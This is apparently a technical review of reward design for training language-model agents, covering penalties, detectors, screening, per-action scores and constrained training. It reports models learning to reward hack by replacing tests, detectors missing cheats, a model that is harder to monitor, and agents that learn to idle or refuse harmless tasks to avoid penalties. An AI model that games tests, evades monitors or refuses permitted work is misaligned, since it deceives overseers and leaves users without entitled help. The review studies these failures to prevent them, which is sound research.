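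GRPO's rescaling makes the early stage worse than these averages suggest. In a group with one cheat, 15 honest failures and no false alarms, a caught cheat earns 0.5 at λ = 3, the same as every other response, so the policy learns nothing. A missed cheat earns 3.5 and gets an advantage of +3.87. In groups like this, the policy therefore learns only from the cheats the detector misses, even if it catches nine out of ten.

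Any λ above 3 gives the caught cheat an advantage of −3.87. Training then discourages cheating on average if the detector catches more than half of these lone cheats, even at weights slightly below the break-even value. If d is only 0.4, the break-even formula predicts that a weight above 7.5 will deter cheating, but in these groups the missed cheats outweigh the caught ones at any weight. This follows from the GRPO formula, but nobody seems to have tested it. It stops applying once cheating is common enough for most groups to contain several cheats, because the size of the penalty then matters again.

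One result from December doesn't match what the break-even weight predicts. None of the three penalised runs at 70% accuracy learned to cheat, though they should have needed a larger penalty to prevent it than the run that learned to cheat at 90%. With three seeds per setting, this could well be luck. In the later study, which used ten seeds, less accurate labels did lead to more cheating.

### Real detectors over ten seeds

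In the November 2026 study, Wong and colleagues also used more realistic detectors, in runs twice as long. They trained a new probe on unrelated examples of deception and used Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, as the judge. With the standard penalty of 3.0, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. Models penalised by the probe ended up slightly worse at coding than before training, while those penalised by the judge ended up slightly better.

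December's probe was trained on examples of the loophole, which designers often don't have. A designer who can collect many examples of a violation may be able to fix the environment instead.

The study reports hit rates and false-alarm rates for its detectors, measured on held-out answers before they were used in training. Together with the reward of 3.0, these give the break-even weight on a problem that the model can't solve:

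| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 24.6 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 7.2 |
| Probe, lenient threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 4.7 |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67.0% | 4.2% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 84.2% | 11.1% | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87.1% | 4.7% | 3.6 |

All of these weights are above 3.0, so the failures are expected from the arithmetic. The strict probe almost never flags an innocent answer, but it misses so many cheats that the penalty would have to be eight times the reward for a correct solution. Moving from the standard to the lenient threshold lowers the break-even weight only a little, and the probe then flags 40% of honest answers. Accuracy also falls from 76% to 70%, so choosing between the two by accuracy would favour the standard threshold,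 despite its slightly higher break-even weight.

The table doesn't explain why models trained with the GLM judge solved 19.4% of problems while those trained with the Qwen judge solved 12.7%, since the two judges have almost the same break-even weight. The untrained model solved about 12%. Training against a detector can make it less reliable, so a weight based on its error rates before training may later be too small.

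In an experiment on writing biographies, the violation was inventing facts to make a text look more detailed. In tests before training, the final version of the probe caught 68% of such texts and falsely flagged 32% of the others. It caught only about 30% of the fabrications that appeared during training. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the probe was flagging honest biographies about as often as fabricated ones, and no penalty weight could have made it useful.

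Random errors also did less harm than the errors of real detectors. True labels degraded to 70% accuracy have a break-even weight of 7.5, higher than any judge in the table. With the same penalty of 3.0, they still matched or beat the standard probe and judge at preventing cheating and preserving performance. Simulating a detector by flipping labels at random will therefore probably give overly optimistic results.

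Wong and colleagues also tested penalty weights of 1.5, 3.0 and 6.0. Larger penalties suppressed cheating more effectively, as did more lenient thresholds. But at the largest weight, a penalty proportional to the probe's score made 40% of runs collapse. The models in those runs stopped solving problems and often wrote a few lines of valid code that didn't attempt the task. In the run the researchers examined in detail, nearly all the answers flagged just before the collapse were innocent.

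This resembles the lower ceiling in the three-policy example, where false alarms reduce the reward for working so much that idling earns more. The graded penalty comes close to a false alarm on every answer, because it penalises any answer with a score above zero. At the largest weight, the average penalty was nearly as big as the reward for a correct solution. Collapses were otherwise rare, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 runs, and two of those involved a different reward for partly correct code.

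### Choosing between penalties and screening

Screening removes the reward for a detected violation but adds no penalty. On a problem where cheating earns more than honest attempts, a caught cheat contributes nothing to the update, and a missed cheat still gets a positive advantage. With d = 0.9, the cheats in a batch push the policy towards cheating about a tenth as hard as they would without screening. A penalty above the break-even weight makes them push the policy away from cheating, which screening never does.

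Screening also becomes less effective as cheating spreads. Suppose 90% of 256 rollouts are cheats, and the detector catches 90% of cheats but also flags 10% of honest attempts. It removes about 207 cheats and 3 honest attempts, leaving about 23 of each. Half of the remaining batch is still cheating, and the update uses fewer than 50 rollouts. In one of the December runs, screening removed more than half of all rollouts, and cheating then took over the rest.

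In the ten-seed study, four of ten screened runs learned to cheat even though true labels removed every cheat from the updates. The cause was the narrow definition of a cheat, which excluded answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Those answers stayed in the batch and earned the full reward, so training reinforced replacing the tests, which led to cheats on harder problems.

A designer who wants the model to leave the tests alone should count any replacement of them as a violation, however good the solution is. If that is difficult, a detector that flags too much can help incidentally. Wong and colleagues chose a high false-alarm rate for screening in their later experiments partly because it would also remove many attempted cheats.

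The method was tested on a medical chatbot that had learned to agree with patients' mistaken self-diagnoses. At its original threshold, the probe caught 18% of these answers and falsely flagged 10% of other answers, and penalties based on it did not help. The improved version added screening and easier questions, and lowered the threshold so that the probe caught 75% and falsely flagged 48%. The share of answers that agreed with a wrong diagnosis then fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

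A detector that flags half of all innocent answers would be hard to use as a penalty. It can still be used for screening, because discarding an answer wastes only computing time, as long as enough answers remain. Screening is therefore preferable when false alarms are the main problem, and a penalty when the violation is already common and has to be reversed. Wong and colleagues recommend screening for probes, but found no benefit from it with judge models. They also note that no method completely removed cheating without some loss of performance.

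All these experiments trained the same small model, and other models may respond differently. When EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of cheating, the GPT-OSS family generalised to cheating on new coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 family. A penalty that limits cheating in Qwen3-4B may be too weak for a model that learns to cheat from fewer examples.

### Production training and what laboratories disclose

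There is much less evidence from the large models that companies deploy. A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 found that models that learned to reward hack in its production training environments also became misaligned in other ways. Penalties based on accurate labels reduced this wider misalignment, which gives developers a reason to deter even cheats that do little damage themselves. But because those labels were accurate, the study offers little guidance on how large a penalty should be when the detector is unreliable. As Wong and colleagues point out, the study also had to prime its models to cheat with prompts or fine-tuning, whereas Qwen3-4B found the loophole without help.

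Companies' own safety reports could fill some of this gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from its pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The card's section on data and training mentions no penalties or weights. This is only one card, and other laboratories may disclose more.

The card reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the detector works equally well on both models and false alarms are rare, Astra misbehaved about half as often. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. If the detector catches a smaller share of Astra's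 violations, it would raise fewer flags even if Astra behaved no better, so violations may have fallen by less than flags did.

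## Penalising individual actions without teaching inaction

A detector that finds a violation can often identify the command that caused it. The designer can then penalise that command alone, without reducing the credit for the rest of the rollout as a whole-rollout penalty would. But the agent may still learn to avoid the penalty by giving up on the task.

### One forbidden command in ten steps

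Suppose the coding agent fixes a bug in ten steps. At step six it deletes a directory that the designer has placed off limits. The deletion has nothing to do with the repair, and the tests pass at the end. The agent's three other attempts at the same bug fail without breaking any rule. These are the advantages under GRPO:

| Penalty | Deletion | Other nine steps | Three failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
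| None | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Whole rollout, λ = 0.5 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Whole rollout, λ = 2 | −1.73 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 2 subtracted from the deletion's advantage | −0.27 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A whole-rollout penalty affects the deletion and the repair in the same way. The update reinforces both when λ < 1, and discourages both while reinforcing the three failures when λ > 1. When λ = 1, all four rewards are equal, so there is no update. Only a penalty on the action itself discourages the deletion and still reinforces the repair without averaging over many other rollouts.

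The action's penalty must still exceed the advantage that the deletion shares with the successful repair, which is 1.73 here and would be 3.87 for a lone success among 16 attempts. If deletions are equally common in successful and failed attempts, these shared advantages average out over many groups, and any positive penalty is eventually enough. If deleting things helps the agent succeed, they don't average out, and the penalty must again exceed a break-even weight.

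A narrow penalty can also miss the decision that led to the violation. Suppose the agent writes at step five that it will clear the directory, which makes the command at step six almost certain. A policy-gradient update changes the log-odds of a sampled token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. At p = 0.99 that factor is 0.01, so penalising only the command has little effect. The penalty has to cover the text where the agent decides, or the algorithm has to pass the penalty back to earlier tokens.

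Some recipes penalise both individual steps and whole rollouts. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one for software, terminal and mathematics tasks. If a tool call leads to an error, the tokens of that step alone receive a penalty of 0.05. If the model makes a malformed call or quits before a minimum number of tool calls, the whole rollout receives a penalty of 0.1. The only positive reward is 1.0 for completing the task. These penalties target clumsy tool use, not safety violations.

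### A rule engine with two channels

Li and Shi's method, RLVP, penalises single actions. A *rule engine*, an ordinary program with no learned judgement, examines each action and the state just before it. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens receive −λ. If it fulfils an outstanding obligation, such as checking a precondition, its tokens receive a credit, b. The reward for completing the task still applies to the whole rollout. RLVP normalises the outcome scores and the action scores separately before combining them, so that neither dominates.

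The recipe also starts training with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour and gradually phases out the action scores once compliance levels off.

Li and Shi first tried this on simulated system administration and customer service. The rules were to verify a precondition before acting, not to repeat a request that had just been refused, and to read something before changing it. The share of violation-free episodes rose from near zero to almost 100%, and task success stayed high. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they had not become passive. The result held for models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The number of seeds for this result is three in the chart's title and five in its caption, and five is listed in the text for the 4-billion-parameter model.

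### Learning from attempts that all fail

The variance of the reward within a group shows whether GRPO has anything to learn from it. For a penalty subtracted from the task reward, Li and Shi's decomposition of that variance becomes

Var(T − λV) = Var(T) + λ²Var(V) − 2λCov(T, V)

If the rollouts all fail or all succeed, T is the same for all of them, and the first and last terms are zero. The remaining term, λ²Var(V), is positive as long as some rollouts contain more violations than others, so the penalty can still produce an update.

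The covariance term matters when violations help the agent. If two attempts pass by cheating and two fail honestly, the variance is 0.25(1 − λ)². At the break-even weight of λ = 1, the reward and penalty cancel exactly, so the variance is zero and the group provides no training signal. Scoring the offending action in its own channel avoids this cancellation because the penalty then applies to different tokens from most of the task reward.

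Li and Shi argue that a penalty can nearly always supply variance, because bad actions are easy to sample early in training. That was true of their agents, which broke rules in almost every episode, but not of a violation that occurs in 0.09% of rollouts, where V is zero throughout almost every group. Their argument is therefore much stronger for penalties on common bad actions than for sparse penalties.

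One experiment tested learning from failure on SWE-smith, a collection of software bugs that the 8-billion-parameter model almost never fixed. The action scores rewarded edits and test runs, and penalised submitting untested edits or repeating a command that had failed. With the outcome reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the action scores, two seeds reached 6.5 and 11.4. Some of that rise is expected because the scores directly reward productive actions. The penalised behaviours also became less frequent, but the agent still fixed none of the bugs.

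Another experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of attaching scores to single actions. The agent had to complete four linked file operations, and Li and Shi counted the share of iterations in which every attempt failed with the same reward. That share was 65% when only the outcome was rewarded. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards such groups and samples replacements, reduced it to 54% but generated 5.6 times as many episodes. Action scores reduced it to 8% with no extra sampling. When Li and Shi combined the same scores into one reward for the whole rollout, the agent needed twice as many episodes to reach the success threshold. This is good evidence that where the scores are attached affects learning speed, at least on this task, but the experiment didn't measure whether it also makes a safety penalty more effective.

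### Destructive commands in a real terminal

The most realistic safety test used TerminalBench, in which an agent runs real shell commands inside a container. The rule engine flagged destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory tree or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B with five seeds per condition:

| Measure | With harm penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
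| Task success | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by a factor of 5.6, and the agents did more work. The spread of 0.63 is nearly as large as the average, so the penalty worked much better in some runs than in others. However, Li and Shi report that the two sets of runs didn't overlap.

The paper describes task success as statistically equal. But with five seeds and this much variation, a 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 12 points worse with the penalty to 8 points better. The results are compatible with the penalty eliminating nearly all of the agent's successes or with a large improvement. Because success rates are so close to zero, the experiment can't show how much the penalty reduces task success.

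It also tests an easy kind of rule. Li and Shi restrict their method to rules that don't affect whether the agent completes the task, so the break-even weight is close to zero. They write elsewhere that breaking such rules often raises apparent success. The break-even weight is then above zero, and their experiments don't show how large the penalty must be.

### How the agents learned to do nothing

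*Inaction* means avoiding penalties by doing nothing, refusing the task or giving up on it. In the three-policy example, idling became the best policy only at a very high λ. With no task reward, idling is the best policy at any positive λ.

Li and Shi produced this failure with a 30-billion-parameter model that had to prove theorems in Lean, a program that checks each proof step. When they penalised steps that caused an error and gave no outcome reward, task success fell to almost zero on all three seeds, because an agent that attempts no proof makes no errors. When they added a credit for good steps, two of the three seeds still collapsed, while the third reached perfect success. Three reward schemes without a penalty avoided collapse on every seed, including one that rewarded any valid step, even a pointless one.

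The penalty backfired on τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline customers, and the failure looks more like one in a real deployment. Agents could easily satisfy generic rules, such as confirming before a risky tool call, by never making risky calls. Within a handful of iterations they stopped making them, although they needed those calls to serve customers.

Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did no such harm. Nor did specific prohibitions, such as changing a basic-economy booking. But neither kind beat the outcome reward alone on average. In one comparison over 20 iterations, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the prohibitions. The remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and no rule covered that. (The better rules also faded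 out early in training, which may account for part of their advantage over the generic ones.)

Some behaviour appears too rarely for any reward to reinforce it. In another task, the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt. Training with outcome rewards, DAPO or compliance credits ended with a success rate of zero. After Li and Shi added one scripted demonstration, the agent succeeded on every held-out case.

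Li and Shi also tried replacing the rule engine with the model's own judgement of its actions. On a customer-service task with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this self-judge caught every violation, and about 6% of its flags were wrong. Agents trained on its penalties averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. Agents trained with the rule engine averaged 0.38 violations, with a success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47. Li and Shi call the rule decisive on every seed, but one perfect run and two complete failures would produce that same success rate and spread.

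### Do the four design rules hold up?

Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments:

- penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress
- keep the outcome reward as the main driver
- pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action
- make sure the agent can reach the compliant behaviour, and that it can't game the target

Penalising a specific action can lead to collapse even when a program can check for it perfectly, as happened with failed proof steps. The action must be checkable, but the agent must also be able to do the task well without taking it. An agent can do its task well without running destructive commands, but it often can't work through a proof without making honest mistakes.

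The ban on penalising a lack of progress is right about penalties for each unproductive step, because the agent can avoid them by taking fewer steps. But Li and Shi go too far in extending it to all omissions. TherapyGym discouraged inaction by penalising its model for ignoring a patient in crisis, and the penalty for quitting early in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* has the same purpose.

Keeping an outcome reward has the strongest support, since training with the penalty collapsed on every seed without one. It is less clear whether an outcome reward is enough, because the theorem-proving sweep has no run that adds only the outcome reward to the same penalty. If the airline agents with generic rules kept their outcome reward, as the standard recipe prescribes, it did not prevent them from failing.

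The evidence for the compliance credit is weaker. The main ablation removes the credit and the demonstrations together, so it can't show which of them made training reliable. On the linked file operations, removing the credit alone left more groups without a learning signal and lowered final success. In theorem proving, the credit kept one run in three from failing.

The hidden precondition shows convincingly that rewards can't reinforce behaviour the agent never tries, although it is a single task built for the purpose. Designers can check for this problem before training by sampling rollouts. When Li and Shi considered rewarding the fraction of hidden tests passed on a set of software bugs, all 156 sampled rollouts scored zero, so the reward would not have helped the agent learn. Their warning against learned judges is less general than it sounds because it is based on small models judging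 themselves.

Fading out the action scores protected final success on the file operations, where agents otherwise drifted towards long, overcautious episodes, but made no clear difference in theorem proving.

All of this comes from one preprint, and a coding agent ran its experiments. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls for its users, but none of the experiments involve live calls. Li and Shi did catch at least one misleading result, a large speed-up in a single pilot run that reversed when they repeated it.

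### Penalising unsafe searches

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) applied action-level rewards to agents that search for information before answering. It found that such agents were often more likely to give harmful answers than the same language models without search. Training them only to answer questions correctly made this worse.

The remedy scores each search query as well as the final answer. An unsafe answer receives −1.5, and a safe one receives 1 to 4 depending on its helpfulness. A safe query receives +1.0 and an unsafe one −3.5, but each query score is multiplied by a weight of 0.01, so the first unsafe query lowers the total reward by only 0.035. The query's reward is applied at its last token. The training algorithm, PPO, credits each token with the rewards that come after it, so the penalty also affects the reasoning that led to the query.

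Zhan and colleagues removed the query reward, the helpfulness score, or both. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's simple averages over three sets of harmful requests. Helpfulness is measured only on safe answers.

| Training | Harmful answers | Helpfulness (1–4) | Attempts that used search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 52.0% | 2.56 | 68.0% |
| Full method | 8.5% | 2.66 | 11.7% |
| No query reward | 14.5% | 2.48 | 33.8% |
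| No helpfulness score | 7.4% | 1.99 | 21.4% |
| Neither | 4.5% | 1.89 | 6.2% |

The agent trained with neither extra term gave the fewest harmful answers, largely by refusing and hardly ever searching. This inaction was mostly confined to harmful requests. On TriviaQA, a set of ordinary factual questions, the agent answered 54.6% correctly, compared with 54.9% for the full method. Some designers would be happy with this behaviour, but Zhan and colleagues wanted the agent to respond to harmful requests with something useful and safe, such as legal context or advice on recognising a scam. The helpfulness score contributed more to this than the other extra term did.

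Adding the query reward reduced both searching and harmful answers when the helpfulness score was also in the reward, but without that score it raised searching from 6.2% to 21.4% and harmful answers from 4.5% to 7.4%. This makes sense because the query reward credits safe queries as well as penalising unsafe ones. A query earns a positive reward on average if its chance of being safe exceeds 3.5/4.5, or about 78%, so an agent with no other reason to search can still gain a little reward by searching safely.

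The ablation therefore tests the query reward's penalty and credit together. It doesn't show how much each contributes, or whether adding the same amounts to the final reward would have worked as well. In a sweep of the query reward's weight, every positive value did better than zero on harmful requests, but larger values made performance on ordinary questions more variable.

Stopping unsafe searches doesn't explain most of the improvement. When Zhan and colleagues blocked the question-answering agent's unsafe queries without changing the agent itself, harmful answers fell only from 52% to 49%. Training also changed how the agent answered. The same model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged safety in training and in the evaluation, so an unsafe answer it misclassified as safe would count as safe in both. Still, training against this separate judge didn't collapse as it did with Li and Shi's self-judge.

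### Ranking whole attempts

Agents can also learn that the timing of an action matters without being scored on individual actions. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as a judge to compare complete attempts at the same task. An agent that follows a malicious instruction and stops halfway can end in much the same state as one that refuses at once, but a judge that compares both attempts can rate the early refusal higher.

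For each task, the agent makes four attempts and the judge compares every pair. A win is worth 1 point and a tie 0.5, so each attempt scores between 0 and 3. The reward also includes smaller terms for format and length, and GRPO applies the result to everything the model wrote in the attempt. The agent also has a tool for refusing and can write an optional block of text for safety checks.

To test the comparisons, Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that rated each attempt separately as appropriate or inappropriate:

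| Measure | Separate ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful tasks | 79% | 87% |
| Refuses harmless tasks | 10% | 15% |
| Follows malicious instructions in the prompt | 51% | 42% |
| Follows malicious instructions in tool output | 44% | 33% |
| Completes harmless tasks on a second benchmark | 89% | 84% |

The comparisons made the agent safer, but they also made it refuse more harmless work, so some of the safety gain may come from general caution. The ablation also does not isolate the effect of comparing attempts. The separate ratings allow only two values, so all four attempts often get the same one, while the comparisons produce a finer scale. A fairer baseline would rate each attempt separately from 0 to 3.

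Another ablation removed the safety-check block. Refusals of harmful tasks fell from 87% to 59%, which supports including the block. Attacks through instructions in the prompt succeeded more often without it, but attacks through tool output succeeded less often, falling from 33% to 24%. Agarwal and colleagues' statement that attacks succeeded more often without the block is therefore true only of the first kind.

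Ranking can reward inaction when the other attempts are poor. In a training example from the paper, a user asks for a summary of recent research on sound therapy. The best attempt, which finds, reads and summarises a research file, gets 2.5 points. A refusal comes second with 2 points, ahead of two general answers with 1 and 0.5. The refusal's advantage from these points alone is +0.63, so the update makes refusing this fairly harmless request more likely. Agarwal and colleagues defend the order by arguing that a refusal is better than an unverified answer.

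The effect on refusals also depended on the starting model. After training, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 13% to 23% in Qwen3-4B and fell from 43% to 19% in Phi-4, which had started out very cautious.

### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

An agent that gets credit for good actions may keep acting just to collect it, which is the opposite of the inaction a penalty can teach. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment on a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward for riding towards its goal and received no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start.

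Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a condition that rules this out. Adding rewards to guide learning, known as *reward shaping*, leaves the best policy unchanged if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the *potential*, assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount, the intermediate terms cancel and the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If the final potential is always zero, every rollout from the same start gets the same total extra reward, so the ranking of policies can't change. Riding in a circle earns no extra reward because it ends at the potential where it began. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can change the best policy in some environments, so a designer needs to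 know more about the environment to rule this out.

A safety penalty has to break this condition. Suppose the potential falls from 0 to −λ when the agent deletes the forbidden directory. The agent then receives a penalty of λ, but the potential must return to 0 at the end of the rollout, which cancels the penalty. The agent would still benefit from the deletion if it increased task reward. If the deletion had no effect on the task, violating and compliant policies would earn the same total reward.

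The condition is more useful for designing credits. If the designer wants the agent to test its edits, a credit for every tested edit encourages the agent to make pointless edits and test them. The designer can instead subtract b from the reward for each edit and add it back when the agent tests that edit. Repeated editing and testing then earns nothing, and an agent that submits untested code loses b per untested edit, provided the designer does not add b back at the end of the episode. Li and Shi do not try this in any of their experiments.

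The proof assumes that each action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In RLVP, the action scores apply only to the action's own tokens. A reward on the last step that offsets the penalty would not change the score of the deletion at step six, so the update would still discourage the deletion. For the same reason, the penalty for an edit would discourage editing even if the agent always ran the tests afterwards. A potential-based credit therefore needs an algorithm that passes later rewards back to earlier actions, as PPO does.

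## Alternatives to a fixed penalty weight

Designers often find it easier to choose an acceptable number of violations than to decide how much task reward to subtract for each one. Constrained training starts from the acceptable number and determines the penalty weight during the run. Other methods apply a fixed weight only above a threshold, or avoid setting a weight by multiplying the task reward by a safety score.

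### A limit instead of a weight

In constrained training, the designer sets a limit L on the average number of violations per rollout. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the most task reward that stays within it:

maximise T subject to V ≤ L

The usual method still subtracts λ for each violation but adjusts λ as training goes on. A weight used this way is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. If V̂ is the violation rate measured in the latest batch of rollouts, the update given in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, amounts to

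λ ← max(0, λ + η(V̂ − L))

where η is the step size. λ rises when measured violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. It stops at zero because a negative penalty would pay the agent for violations.

Suppose the coding agent may edit the tests in at most 5% of rollouts, λ starts at 0.5 and η is 4.

| Update | λ during the batch | Measured rate | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.50 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.10 |
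| 2 | 1.10 | 8% | 1.10 + 4 × 0.03 = 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 2% | 1.22 − 4 × 0.03 = 1.10 |

The first update raises the multiplier λ above 1, the break-even weight for bugs the agent can't fix, without anyone having to calculate that weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of violation.

While violations stay below the limit, λ falls, and the agent may start to violate more. In the lava grid world from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, learned multipliers with a 1% limit let lava visits rise towards 1% during training. A designer who wants fewer violations has to set a lower limit, but with a limit of zero, V̂ − 0 is never negative, so λ can never fall. If even careful work causes occasional accidents, λ eventually rises far enough to make idling the better choice.

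Constrained training is also limited by the convex hull. In the hard version of the three-policy example, no weight selects careful work, and the best policy switches from the shortcut to idling at λ = 2. With a limit of 0.3 violations per rollout, an agent that always finds the best policy takes the shortcut while λ is below 2, which raises λ, and idles while λ is above 2, which lowers it. It takes the shortcut in about 60% of updates and idles in the rest. The average over the run meets the limit, but the designer keeps only the final model, which either takes the shortcut or idles.

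A KL penalty can let λ settle. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that with such a penalty, the best policy's average cost never rises as λ rises. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β, the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger β makes the cost fall gradually instead of jumping. They use this result to find λ by binary search on a sample of answers, then use that λ to steer a finished model without retraining it.

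### The Safe RLHF comparison

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained training to language models. They asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and trained a separate scoring model on each set. The one trained on harmlessness, called the *cost model*, gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. They then trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit.

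To test the adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. At 0.01 and 0.5, the models became more helpful but less harmless, and at 5, 10 and 100 the reverse happened. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but they report that these models still improved less than the one trained with the adaptive multiplier.

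The failures at the two ends of the sweep are convincing, since the weights there differ by a factor of 10,000. The adaptive run's advantage over fixed weights of 1 and 2 is less certain, because each weight seems to have had a single training run and a language model was the only judge in this comparison. The advantage is also puzzling in theory, because if the multiplier settles at some value, a run with λ fixed at that value from the start has the same best policy. The adaptive run could still do better because a changing weight helps the model learn, or because the right value lay between those in the sweep. Dai and colleagues also divided the adaptive update by 1 + λ, which keeps its size steady, but their formula for the fixed-weight runs has no such division. A fixed run at the multiplier's average value, with the same division, would have helped separate these explanations.

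Over three rounds of the full method, harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, according to human raters. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also used newly collected preference data and, from the second round on, added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model.

A limit on the average harm score lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. If higher scores mean more harm and the limit is zero, three answers scoring −3 each offset one scoring 9. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* avoids this by scoring each violation as yes or no, so a limit of 0.01 allows violations in 1% of rollouts.

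### A fixed penalty above a threshold

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for going back to a fixed weight. They object that an adaptive multiplier needs constant tuning and guarantees safety only on average over the course of training, as in the alternation between cheating and idling above. They instead maximise

T − λ × max(V − L, 0)

where V is the average cost. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows in proportion to the excess above it.

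This is an *exact penalty*: above a certain size, every λ leads to the same policy, the best one within the limit. Let T* be that policy's task reward and λ* the value at which an ideal multiplier would settle. At that price no policy does better than T*, so T − λ*(V − L) ≤ T* for every policy. A policy over the limit then has a penalised reward of at most

T* − (λ − λ*)(V − L)

which is less than T* whenever λ is greater than λ*.

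In the easy version of the three-policy example, subtracting 20 for every violation made idling the best choice, because careful work breaks the rule by accident in 5% of rollouts. With a limit of 10%, those accidents incur no penalty, so idling is never the best choice, however large λ is. The designer only needs λ above 0.44, the weight at which careful work and the shortcut score the same. But if the limit is 3%, even careful work exceeds it, and λ has to be above 16.

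The argument requires a finite λ*, which exists if some policy stays strictly below the limit and the agent can mix policies at random. It also assumes that training finds the best policy and measures V exactly. The designer must also know roughly how large λ* is, which is much the same problem as choosing a weight.

Pandit and colleagues' theorem gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't require λ*. If the reward's absolute value never exceeds R_max, a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the average cost no more than ε above the limit. For an R_max of 1 and an allowed excess of 0.1%, that means a weight of at least 1,000. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative reward. Reward models often give negative scores, and in that case the weight must be twice as large for the same argument to hold. In training, Pandit and colleagues use what they call a moderate λ, chosen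 by trying several values, rather than the weight given by the theorem.

The choice still matters in their ablation. With λ between 3 and 10, about half of the formerly unsafe answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, became safe, but many others stayed unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, every answer was safe by the cost model's score, but many safe answers became much less helpful. The appendix calls the smaller weights "dynamic" in one place and "tuned" in another, so it is unclear whether the comparison is only between a small and a large penalty or also between an adaptive and a fixed one.

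A second ablation separates the new objective from the new cost model, which Pandit and colleagues trained on plain safe or unsafe labels instead of rankings. Human raters judged the answers:

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above threshold | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
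| New | Fixed penalty above threshold | 93.6% | 90.3% |

On its own, changing the cost model helped more than changing the objective, and making both changes helped by more than the two separate gains added together. On 1,000 labelled answers, the Safe RLHF cost model caught all 534 unsafe ones but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. If those were yes-or-no penalties, the difference between its hit rate and false-alarm rate would be only 0.09, and the break-even weight would be about eleven times the one for a perfect detector. The new cost model's difference is 0.94. (Dai and colleagues had reported 85–96% accuracy for their cost models, so the two evaluations probably used different test data or cut-offs.)

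The fixed penalty did better with both cost models, which is some evidence for it. But the prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' own test set, and the table appears to show only one trained model per row.

### Limits that one batch cannot measure

Both methods compare measured violations with a limit, which is difficult when violations are rare. In a batch of 256 rollouts, the measured rate can only be 0%, 0.39%, 0.78% and so on. If the limit is 0.1%, an agent that violates exactly that often will have no violations in 77% of batches, and a measured rate of nearly four times the limit or more in the rest. An agent at twice the limit will still have no violations in 60% of batches.

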